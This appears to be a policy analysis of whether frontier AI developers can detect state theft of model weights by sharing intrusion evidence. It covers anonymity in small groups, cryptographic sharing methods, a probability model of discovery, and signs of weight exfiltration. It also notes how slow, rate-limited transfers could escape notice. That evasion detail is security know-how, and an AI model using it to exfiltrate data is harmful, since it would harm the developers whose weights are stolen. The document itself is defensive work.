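Suppose one of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum sends the others an unsigned report about an intruder. Each recipient knows that it did not send the report, which leaves five possible senders. We can measure a recipient's uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely answers. With n equally likely senders, the uncertainty is log₂ n bits, or about 2.3 bits for five senders.

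Now suppose the report mentions a cloud provider that only two of the five use. The reader has even odds of guessing the source.

| Size of the group | 6 | 250 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates, leaving out the reader | 5 | 249 | 4,999 |
| Uncertainty in bits | 2.3 | 8.0 | 12.3 |
| Candidates after a detail that fits two in five | 2 | About 100 | About 2,000 |
| Remaining uncertainty in bits | 1.0 | 6.6 | 11.0 |

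The detail reduces the source's anonymity by about 1.3 bits whatever the size of the group, but the source in a group of six started with only 2.3 bits.

In practice the candidates are not equally likely. A reader may have heard that one developer has just called in investigators or made all its staff change their passwords. Members of a small group can also ask each other whether the report is theirs, which nobody could do with 5,000 firms. If three of the five truthfully say it isn't, two candidates remain, even if the report itself contains no clues.

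Sharing a report through a larger group protects the sender's anonymity only if many members could have sent it. A report that someone copied a frontier model's weights could have come from only a few developers, wherever it is shared, whereas a report of a backdoor in a common network appliance, with no mention of AI, could have come from thousands of companies. A developer could therefore keep its anonymity more easily in the technology industry's ISAC than among its direct competitors, if it left out what the intruder was after.

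### What a report loses when the clues come out

The details that show others where to search often identify the victim. These examples are invented, except for the imitation domains, which attackers used against the insurer Anthem.

| Detail | What it gives away | What recipients lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| A domain that imitates the victim's name | The victim | An exact domain to look up |
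| The make of appliance the intruder entered through | Which developers use it | Which machines to examine |
| The storage service that held the weights | Which cloud provider the victim uses | Which logs to search |
| The exact times of the intruder's logins | The victim, if it had a known outage that day | The period to check |

A go-between can sometimes disguise a detail and keep it useful. Instead of listing the domains that imitated Anthem's name, it could advise recipients to search for domains that imitate their own. The make of an appliance is harder to disguise. "Check your network appliances" would protect the source, but could mean weeks of work for a recipient that has hundreds of them.

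### Defense contractors and large banks

The Pentagon has run an intermediary for its contractors since a pilot in 2007, according to Nextgov's *Increased trust boosts Pentagon-industry info sharing* (2014). Participating contractors report intrusions to a center called DCISE, which analyses the reports and sends threat information back to the participants.

In its rules for the programme, the Department of Defense (2012) recognised that a company can be identified without being named. The rules protect "attribution information", which includes facts that together point to a company, such as the location of its facilities. The Code of Federal Regulations allowed only officials and support contractors bound by confidentiality to see this information. The version in force in 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Department of Defense (DoD) Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS)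 Activities* (2015), requires contractors to mark it themselves as far as they can, and lets the department send other members threat information that does not reveal the source. A law firm's note on the 2012 rules, *DoD Enhances Industrial Base Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, criticised them for giving little detail on how officials would decide what was safe to release.

Numbers made that decision easier. The Department of Defense planned for 250 companies in the first year under the new rules and 750 within three years, each filing about five reports a year. With 250 members, a report can contain a revealing detail or two and still leave dozens of candidates. ExecutiveGov puts the membership in 2026 at 1,300. (Nextgov's figure for 2014 was 2,650, which may have included companies that were eligible but had not joined.)

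A Pentagon official told Nextgov and others at a 2014 event that contractors had proved "really good at figuring out where the bad actors were" and at passing indicators to their peers. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many intrusions were found. ExecutiveGov reports that up to 95 percent of the center's threat data is missing from commercial sources. Most commercial feeds barely overlap with one another either, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds.

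AI developers would find some of the Pentagon's conditions awkward. Unless officials grant an exception, a member may show the government's information, even if it is unclassified, only to US citizens within the company, and may use it only on systems in the United States.

In a separate, much smaller Pentagon pilot, the government gave threat signatures to internet providers, which used them to scan the traffic of 17 participating contractors. Evidence flowed from the government to the companies, so the pilot did not have to hide a victim's identity. Five of the 17 contractors withdrew, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon cyber-threat sharing program lost participants* (2012).

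The large banks' closed group is closer in size to the Frontier Model Forum. In October 2016 FS-ISAC (2016) announced the group, the Financial Systemic Analysis & Resilience Center, which would study cyber threats to the financial system as a whole and work with the government on them. American Banker's *FS-ISAC Establishes Big Bank Group to Tackle Systemic Risk* names the eight members, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs. CyberScoop reports that the Department of Homeland Security had designated all eight as critical.

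An unsigned report in that group would have had seven possible sources from any other member's point of view, which is 2.8 bits of anonymity. But the group's main job was analysis, and it was to distribute its results through FS-ISAC, which had thousands of members and remained the place for everyday threat reports. Publishing only the results could keep those thousands of members from learning which bank was breached, but would do little to hide it from the other seven banks in the group.

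### Comparing lists without showing them

Private set intersection is a cryptographic method by which two companies find out which entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. One common version relies on the fact that raising a number to two powers gives the same result in either order. Here it is with very small numbers:

1. Companies A and B use the same public formula to turn each domain on their lists into a number. A's domains become 3 and 4, and B's become 3 and 6. Neither knows the other's numbers.
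2. A picks a secret number, 5. It raises 3 and 4 to the fifth power, divides each result by 23 and keeps the remainders, 13 and 12. It sends these to B.
3. B picks its own secret, 7, and does the same to A's remainders with the seventh power. It returns 9 and 16. It also sends its own domains treated with the seventh power, 2 and 3.
4. A treats B's 2 and 3 with the fifth power and gets 9 and 13. The 9 appears in both results, so A knows that its first domain is also on B's list.

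A cannot tell what B's other domain is. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work backwards by trial and error. B learns only how many entries A submitted, as in the version that *Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation* (2014) describes. In a stricter variant, A learns only how many entries match.

This protects the lists but not the companies' identities, because A knows it is dealing with B. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) extends the idea to a larger group that wants to find every internet address that appears in the logs of at least a chosen number of members.

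With a threshold of two, their method works roughly like this. The members share a secret key, which they use to turn each address into a number. Each member multiplies that number by its own membership number and sends the result to a central computer, the aggregator. If an address becomes 4, member 1 sends 4 and member 2 sends 8. On a graph, the points (1, 4) and (2, 8) lie on a straight line through zero, so the aggregator can infer that both came from the same address. If member 2 had sent 11 for a different address, the line would have missed zero. The aggregator tells the members which of their entries matched, without learning the address.

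Arpaci and colleagues tested the method on logs from a Canadian security programme for universities and research institutions. It took 170 seconds for 33 institutions with up to 144,045 addresses each, whereas the best earlier method would have needed days.

Because the members compare ordinary connection logs, they could notice an attacker that none of them had detected on their own. Arpaci and colleagues cite research in which a simple rule caught 95 percent of attacks on multiple institutions. The rule treated any outside address as malicious if it contacted several institutions within a short time.

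The method reveals more when only six developers take part. The aggregator sees which members share an address, so it could learn that the same suspicious machine had contacted two particular developers. A developer that gets a match at a threshold of two knows that at least one of its five competitors has the address too. A threshold of three would reveal less, but it would miss a spy who had attacked only two developers.

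A developer could also cheat by adding addresses it had never seen, perhaps from a government advisory about one espionage group, to find out whether a competitor had them. Arpaci and colleagues acknowledge that even versions designed to withstand dishonest members cannot prevent this.

Above all, entries match only if they are identical, because changing one character of a domain produces an unrelated number. Mandiant never saw BRICKSTORM's operators use the same file or control domain at two victims, so comparing those traces would have found no matches, just as it would for companies with no attacker in common. Developers could compare standard codes for techniques instead, but a code for "logged in with a stolen password" would match at almost every company.

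### Adding up secret numbers

In secure multi-party computation, several parties calculate a result from numbers that each keeps secret. Suppose three companies want to know their total number of break-ins. Each splits its own number into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one piece, and gives one to each of the others.

| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Break-ins |
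|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's number | 9 | −4 | −3 | 2 |
| B's number | 5 | 1 | −6 | 0 |
| C's number | −2 | 8 | −3 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 5 | −12 | 5 |

Each company announces the total of the pieces it holds, and the three totals add up to 5. No company has seen another's number.

At MIT, de Castro, Lo and colleagues (2020) used encryption to do something similar in *SCRAM*. Each company fills in and encrypts a spreadsheet, and the system adds up the matching cells while they are still encrypted (Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, *Mind the Gap*). No one can read the totals until every company has used its own key (Help Net Security, *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*).

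MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* reports that seven large companies took part in the first trial and entered 50 incidents. The costliest failures included poor malware protection, poor log handling, and traffic through network ports that should have been closed. Every company had said it blocked such ports.

Reynolds and colleagues count six companies in that trial, not seven. The counts may differ because one company formatted its data wrongly, a problem that *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) notes. Such mistakes are hard to correct when nobody is allowed to look at the individual entries. A later round had 25 companies, and Weitzner's *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (2024) presents results from 84 municipalities.

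The encryption protects what each company enters, but the totals can still reveal it. If six developers report one theft between them, each developer that reported none knows that the victim is one of the other five. If the five that reported none share their answers with each other, they can identify the victim. In *Advancing SCRAM*, Magrefty showed mathematically that SCRAM's totals could reveal sensitive information about individual participants, and found existing remedies inadequate for small groups.

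One standard remedy is to make some answers random. Suppose each developer, when asked whether anyone has stolen its weights, secretly tosses a coin. On heads it answers truthfully. On tails it tosses again and says yes for heads and no for tails. Six developers will give an average of 1.5 yeses if there have been no thefts and 2 if there has been one, a difference too small to detect in a single round. With 5,000 firms, 500 thefts would raise the average from 1,250 yeses to 1,500, far more than chance would explain. Magrefty proposes a version of this technique for small groups, along with a method that reports clusters of similar values.

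Even a perfectly private total would do little to help find an intruder, because it does not show where to search. SCRAM's designers instead aimed to show companies which defences deserve more money.

### Sharing under one's own name

Anonymity protects six developers so little that they might do better to give it up, because a named source can answer recipients' questions. *Incentives and Challenges for Information Sharing*, from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists poor-quality information and damage to reputation among the obstacles to sharing. Anonymity eases the worry about reputation but makes the information harder to judge.

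Groups that share under their own names rely on rules about what members may disclose outside the group. *Network Security Information Exchange*, a guide to setting up such groups, includes the Traffic Light Protocol, a sample non-disclosure agreement and the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Such rules are meant to keep outsiders from learning a victim's name. For six companies, that is a more realistic aim than hiding the name from one another.

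They do not remove the risk of lawsuits or lost contracts. The Department of Defense also warned that an attacker may already be inside a recipient's systems. The attacker could then read the recipient's email and learn which developer had detected the intrusion, and how.

The developers could withhold their names until they had a match. A go-between would first send out only a domain or the make of an appliance, without mentioning AI. If a second developer found the same trace, the go-between would introduce the two, and each would want the other to keep quiet about its breach. Hugging Face and OpenAI were similarly dependent on each other in July 2026, when each held evidence that the other needed. But a developer whose only evidence is how the spy behaved has no such trace to send out first. It would have to describe its own network from the start, and its competitors could probably work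 out whose it was.

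## Whether a handful of AI developers gives enough signal to reveal weight theft

Even if the six members of the Frontier Model Forum overcame these difficulties and shared whatever they found, a developer whose weights a spy had copied would have only five peers that might notice the same spy. A bank or retailer may have thousands.

### The five conditions as a formula

Firm B found its intruder in the invented case because five conditions held at once. For a breached developer in a group of n, the chance of learning about the intruder from its n − 1 peers is roughly

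*m* × [1 − (1 − *a* × *d* × *r* × *s*)ⁿ⁻¹]

Each letter is a probability:

- *a*: the same attacker also goes after a given peer
- *d*: that peer detects the attacker
- *r*: the attacker left a searchable trait there that it also left at the victim
- *s*: the peer shares the evidence in time
- *m*: the victim has the records and the staff to find the match

Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI developers, so all the values here are assumptions. Let *a* be 0.5, *d* 0.3, *r* 0.3 and *s* 0.5. Multiplying them gives any one peer a 2.25 percent chance of supplying useful evidence. With five peers, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9775⁵, or 10.8 percent. If *m* is 0.7, the victim's chance of discovery is 7.5 percent.

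| Assumed situation | *r* | *s* | Peers | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful attacker, hesitant sharing | 0.3 | 0.5 | 5 | 7.5% |
| The same in a large industry | 0.3 | 0.5 | 100 | 63% |
| Attacker reuses its methods, peers share promptly | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5 | 33% |

With a careful attacker and hesitant sharing, the victim would need about 55 peers to have an even chance. A group of six developers can't add that many, but it can raise *d* with better monitoring, *s* with better agreements, and *r* somewhat by searching for an attacker's habits as well as its file hashes.

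The chance of discovery can never exceed *m*. Even if a thousand peers sent perfect evidence, a victim with an *m* of 0.7 would still miss the intruder three times in ten, because its logs had expired or had never covered the right machine. Missing logs are the main obstacle in a large industry, but with only six developers the bigger problem is that useful evidence will probably never arrive. Perfect records would raise the chance of discovery only from 7.5 percent to 10.8 percent.

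### When one blind spot affects everyone

The formula treats each peer's success or failure as independent. But developers buy many of the same security products and network appliances, so a spy who hides where one developer keeps no logs, as BRICKSTORM's operators did at their victims, may go undetected by all of them.

The average *d* could still be 0.3 if all the peers can detect the same three attackers in ten and none can detect the other seven. Similarly, an average *r* of 0.3 could mean that three attackers in ten use the same tools everywhere and the rest build new ones for each target.

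| Assumption | 5 peers | 100 peers |
|---|---|---|
| Every peer's chances are independent | 7.5% | 63% |
| Either all peers can detect the attacker or none can | 6.8% | 21% |
| The same, and the attacker reuses its tools everywhere or nowhere | 4.8% | 6.3% |

Shared weaknesses reduce the chance of detection most in a large group, because its advantage was that at least one member would probably happen to notice the attacker. Five peers had little of that advantage to lose. The victim's records may have the same weaknesses, so *m* could be lowest for the attackers that peers find hardest to detect.

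If developers use different equipment, one of them is more likely to see signs of an attack that the others can't, but the evidence from its system is harder to look up in theirs.

### A state that needs only one model

A state that wants a frontier model needs to steal only one. If it attacks a single developer, *a* is zero, and so is the chance of discovery through peers, no matter how well those peers monitor their networks or how freely they share information.

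It could also afford to build tools for that target alone. RAND's report on securing model weights (2024) divides attackers into five levels of capability. The second-highest level includes the leading states' standard operations, which they can run more than 100 times a year. The highest level consists of the few operations that the most capable states prioritise, with dedicated teams that can tailor their research to one organisation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for stopping these top operations, assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. New malware and servers would take up little of that budget.

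The developers' chances therefore depend heavily on whether a state treats the theft as a priority. If the theft is one job among a hundred, the team will probably reuse tools to save effort, and the chances are closer to 33 percent. If it is one of a handful, *r* could be close to zero.

Past cases may make the odds of discovery look better than they are. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Cloud Hopper, SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon are known because someone detected them, and the attackers may have been less careful than those who remain undetected.

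Even when a state attacks several developers, the first victim has no earlier victim to warn it. It can still learn of the theft if a later victim catches the spy, but only if it has kept its records long enough. Suppose a spy copies developer A's weights in January and leaves, breaks into developer B in October, and gets caught there in December. B shares its evidence the same day. If A keeps logs for 90 days, it can search back only to September and will find no trace of the January theft.

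With two years of logs, A would probably find the theft, but eleven months late. It could not get the weights back, but before training its next model it could close the route the spy had used. It would also know that someone else could run the stolen model without safeguards.

### Reasons to expect more than one target

A state cannot know in advance which developer's defences will fail or which will have the best model next year, so it may attack several. Reusing an attack also saves money. RAND points out that states maintain reusable attack capabilities, and that a flaw in widely used software costs little to exploit again once someone has found it. However, each use risks revealing the flaw. Salt Typhoon's operators got into at least nine American carriers, even though one large carrier could have given them a great many call records.

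Distillation shows wide interest in American models. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the agencies said that six Chinese companies had extracted capabilities from four competing developers' models, Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. CNN reported in *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (Egypt Independent, 2026) that the companies' alleged motives were to save money and reach the market faster. This is only weak evidence about break-ins, because copying a second model through its public service takes a few thousand more accounts, whereas a second break-in is a new operation that could expose the first.

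A state that tries all six developers will probably fail at some of them, and those failures may be the best source of evidence. A developer that has blocked an attack has little reason for embarrassment and can tell the others within a day. In October 2024 OpenAI reported that a suspected Chinese group had emailed malware to its employees that year without success. It said industry partners had played a key role in identifying the attempts. If the same group had succeeded at another developer, that developer could have used OpenAI's account of the emails to search for signs of the breach.

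A few alert peers would also help. With *a* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.3, there is a 56 percent chance that at least one of the five peers is attacked and notices. The victim usually doesn't benefit, because the attacker has changed its tools or the peer keeps quiet. If the attacker reuses its methods, the peers share promptly, and two of the five detect nine attackers in ten, the victim's chance of discovery rises to 51 percent.

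### Known break-ins at AI developers

State hackers have broken into at least two of the Forum's six members. Google lost intellectual property in Operation Aurora, long before it had a frontier model, and Midnight Blizzard reached Microsoft's source code. Neither company reported a theft of model weights.

A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, an incident that *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites as one of several lapses at frontier developers. The New York Times reported in 2024 that the hacker had taken details of OpenAI's technology from employees' discussions but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Even if they were right, a competitor breached by the same hacker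 would have had no information about OpenAI's break-in to help it discover its own for over a year.

Weights have also leaked in other ways. RAND says that by 2024 at least one leading model, and arguably a second, had leaked permanently. It cites Meta's language model, which appeared online in March 2023, and a leak that the French developer Mistral confirmed in January 2024. Both leaks were easy to discover because people could download the files, whereas a spy would keep them private.

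As of 5 December 2026, there was no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier developer's weights. The previous day's Financial Times report was about weak defences, not a theft. According to Faisal's account of the report, Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at Anthropic and OpenAI, said that the two companies were "not even fully" at RAND's level 3. If that is right, a *d* of 0.3 against a capable state may be too high.

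### Cloud hosts and suppliers as extra observers

Far more than six companies could notice someone stealing model weights. AI developers rent computers from cloud companies, buy chips from a few makers and depend on outside software, and a spy may attack any of these suppliers to reach a developer. Recent supplier breaches have shown how one intruder can reach many customers.

Suppose 200 such companies join the exchange, and each is a tenth as likely as a developer to be attacked by the same spy. Their *a* is then 0.05, and the other assumptions stay the same as for the careful attacker. Together they help about as much as 20 more developers would, raising the victim's chance of discovery from 7.5 to 30 percent. This increase is almost as large as the one the six developers could get by raising *r* and *s* to 0.9, and it does not require the attacker to become careless.

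Cloud hosts could contribute the most. A host keeps its own records of connections to and from its customers' machines, and a spy who has stolen a developer's administrator password normally cannot delete those records. If two developers rent from the same host and the spy uses the same server to attack both, the host could link the attacks before either developer noticed anything.

The host faces several obstacles. It needs a reason to search and permission from its customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with AI companies that rent from them, so a developer may not want them examining its traffic. The host may also be a victim itself, as Microsoft was when Storm-0558 obtained its signing key.

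Two proposals would bring in more observers. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND report, suggests a sharing organisation for the AI supply chain, with hardware vendors and service providers as members. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends that the NSA extend its existing industry partnerships to AI developers, data centres and other places that hold frontier weights, and help them detect threats. The NSA could compare what it saw there with what it knows from spying on foreign governments, which no developer can do. Participation would be voluntary.

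### Signs that someone is taking weights

An intruder in a developer's network may want payroll data, customers' conversations or the weights. The developer can tell that the intruder wants the weights only if the intruder does something specific to weight theft.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What another developer could search for |
|---|---|---|
| An account opens weight files it has never used | A researcher has started a new project | The way the intruder got the account |
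| An unusual amount of data leaves the network | Staff are moving a model to another data centre | The address that received the data |
| Somebody opens a decoy file made to look like weights | An employee is curious, or a backup program copies everything | The tool or address the intruder used |
| Logging stops on a server that holds weights | The server is faulty or under maintenance | The command that stopped it |

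Signs of weight theft at one developer do not transfer well to another. If a spy at developer A opened a file called "model-final" in one company's storage service, developer B gains nothing by searching for that name in a different service. The ordinary evidence of how the spy got in, moved around and sent data out may match, but it could equally have come from a theft of payroll data. The signs of weight theft mainly help the first victim realise how serious its intrusion is. That developer can then share the ordinary evidence without mentioning weights.

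The most promising sign of weight theft is the size of the transfer. RAND says that frontier models take up terabytes and expects them to grow, which makes copying them easier to notice. A thief could copy a 2-terabyte model in 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, and a sudden transfer of that size ought to set off an alarm. A patient thief could instead take 20 gigabytes a day for 100 days. Each day's transfer would be about as much data as five million chatbot answers of 4 kilobytes each, so it could be hard to spot in the traffic of a popular service.

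A limit on how fast data can leave the weight servers would make such a slow theft take even longer. At 1 megabit per second, copying the same model would take 185 days even if the thief used the whole connection. Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit like this around "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that hold the most sensitive models inside a network with no outside connections. Their draft does not settle how low the limit should be. They want developers to be able to reach this level of security by 2028 or 2029.

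RAND's interviewees disagreed sharply about how well such limits work. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that need not get in the way of legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The interviewees disagreed even more widely about defence against top-priority state operations. Some thought RAND's level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best ones.

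Developers also lack common rules for recording these signs. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures in RAND's levels 2 to 4 with five existing sets of security standards. They found no detailed standards for measures such as monitoring access to weights, limiting output or setting decoys. Each developer therefore has to design its own alarms, and an alert at one may have no equivalent at another.

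The draft standard could change that. Its acknowledgments list OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind. If their companies built similar enclaves with similar logs, a search that worked at one would be more likely to work at the others. But a spy who found a way around the shared design could use it at every company without setting off an alarm. Isolated enclaves would also leave cloud hosts with less traffic to observe.

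Some thefts would leave no traces of this kind. A bribed employee might use only their own account, with no malware or outside server for a peer to look up. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. A spy might also take the methods used to build a model instead of the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that weights can be kept on secured servers, whereas such methods are spread across code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a conversation. A limit on outgoing data would not stop such a leak, and the logs might contain nothing to share.

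### What a developer can conclude from silence

Mitch and colleagues describe how developers and the government could share evidence. Intelligence agencies that learn of a campaign against AI developers would write a warning that does not reveal their sources. A lead agency would pass it to the developers' security teams, who would search their systems and report back even if they found nothing. The agency would combine the answers, remove the names and send the results to the intelligence agencies. It would then give more detail to any developer that found a match.

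This would help with the first-victim problem, because the first clue could come from a spy agency instead of another developer. Reports of "nothing found" are also useful, because silence could mean either that a developer searched thoroughly and found nothing or that it never opened the message.

Mitch and colleagues are cautious about how much this would achieve. Companies made little use of many earlier government sharing schemes, and more information can make the important clue harder to find. Their interviewees complained that official warnings were sometimes irrelevant and that too many agencies were involved. In a 2019 survey they cite, only 17 percent of respondents named ISACs or similar bodies as their main source of threat information.

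The formula also implies that hearing nothing should reassure a developer only slightly. Suppose a developer puts the chance that a state has stolen its weights at 20 percent. If sharing would reveal 7.5 percent of such thefts and never raises a false alarm, silence should lower that estimate only to 18.8 percent. If sharing would reveal 33 percent, the estimate should fall to 14.3 percent. Once somebody has found a trait that the attacker is known to have used, a thorough search for it would justify a larger change.
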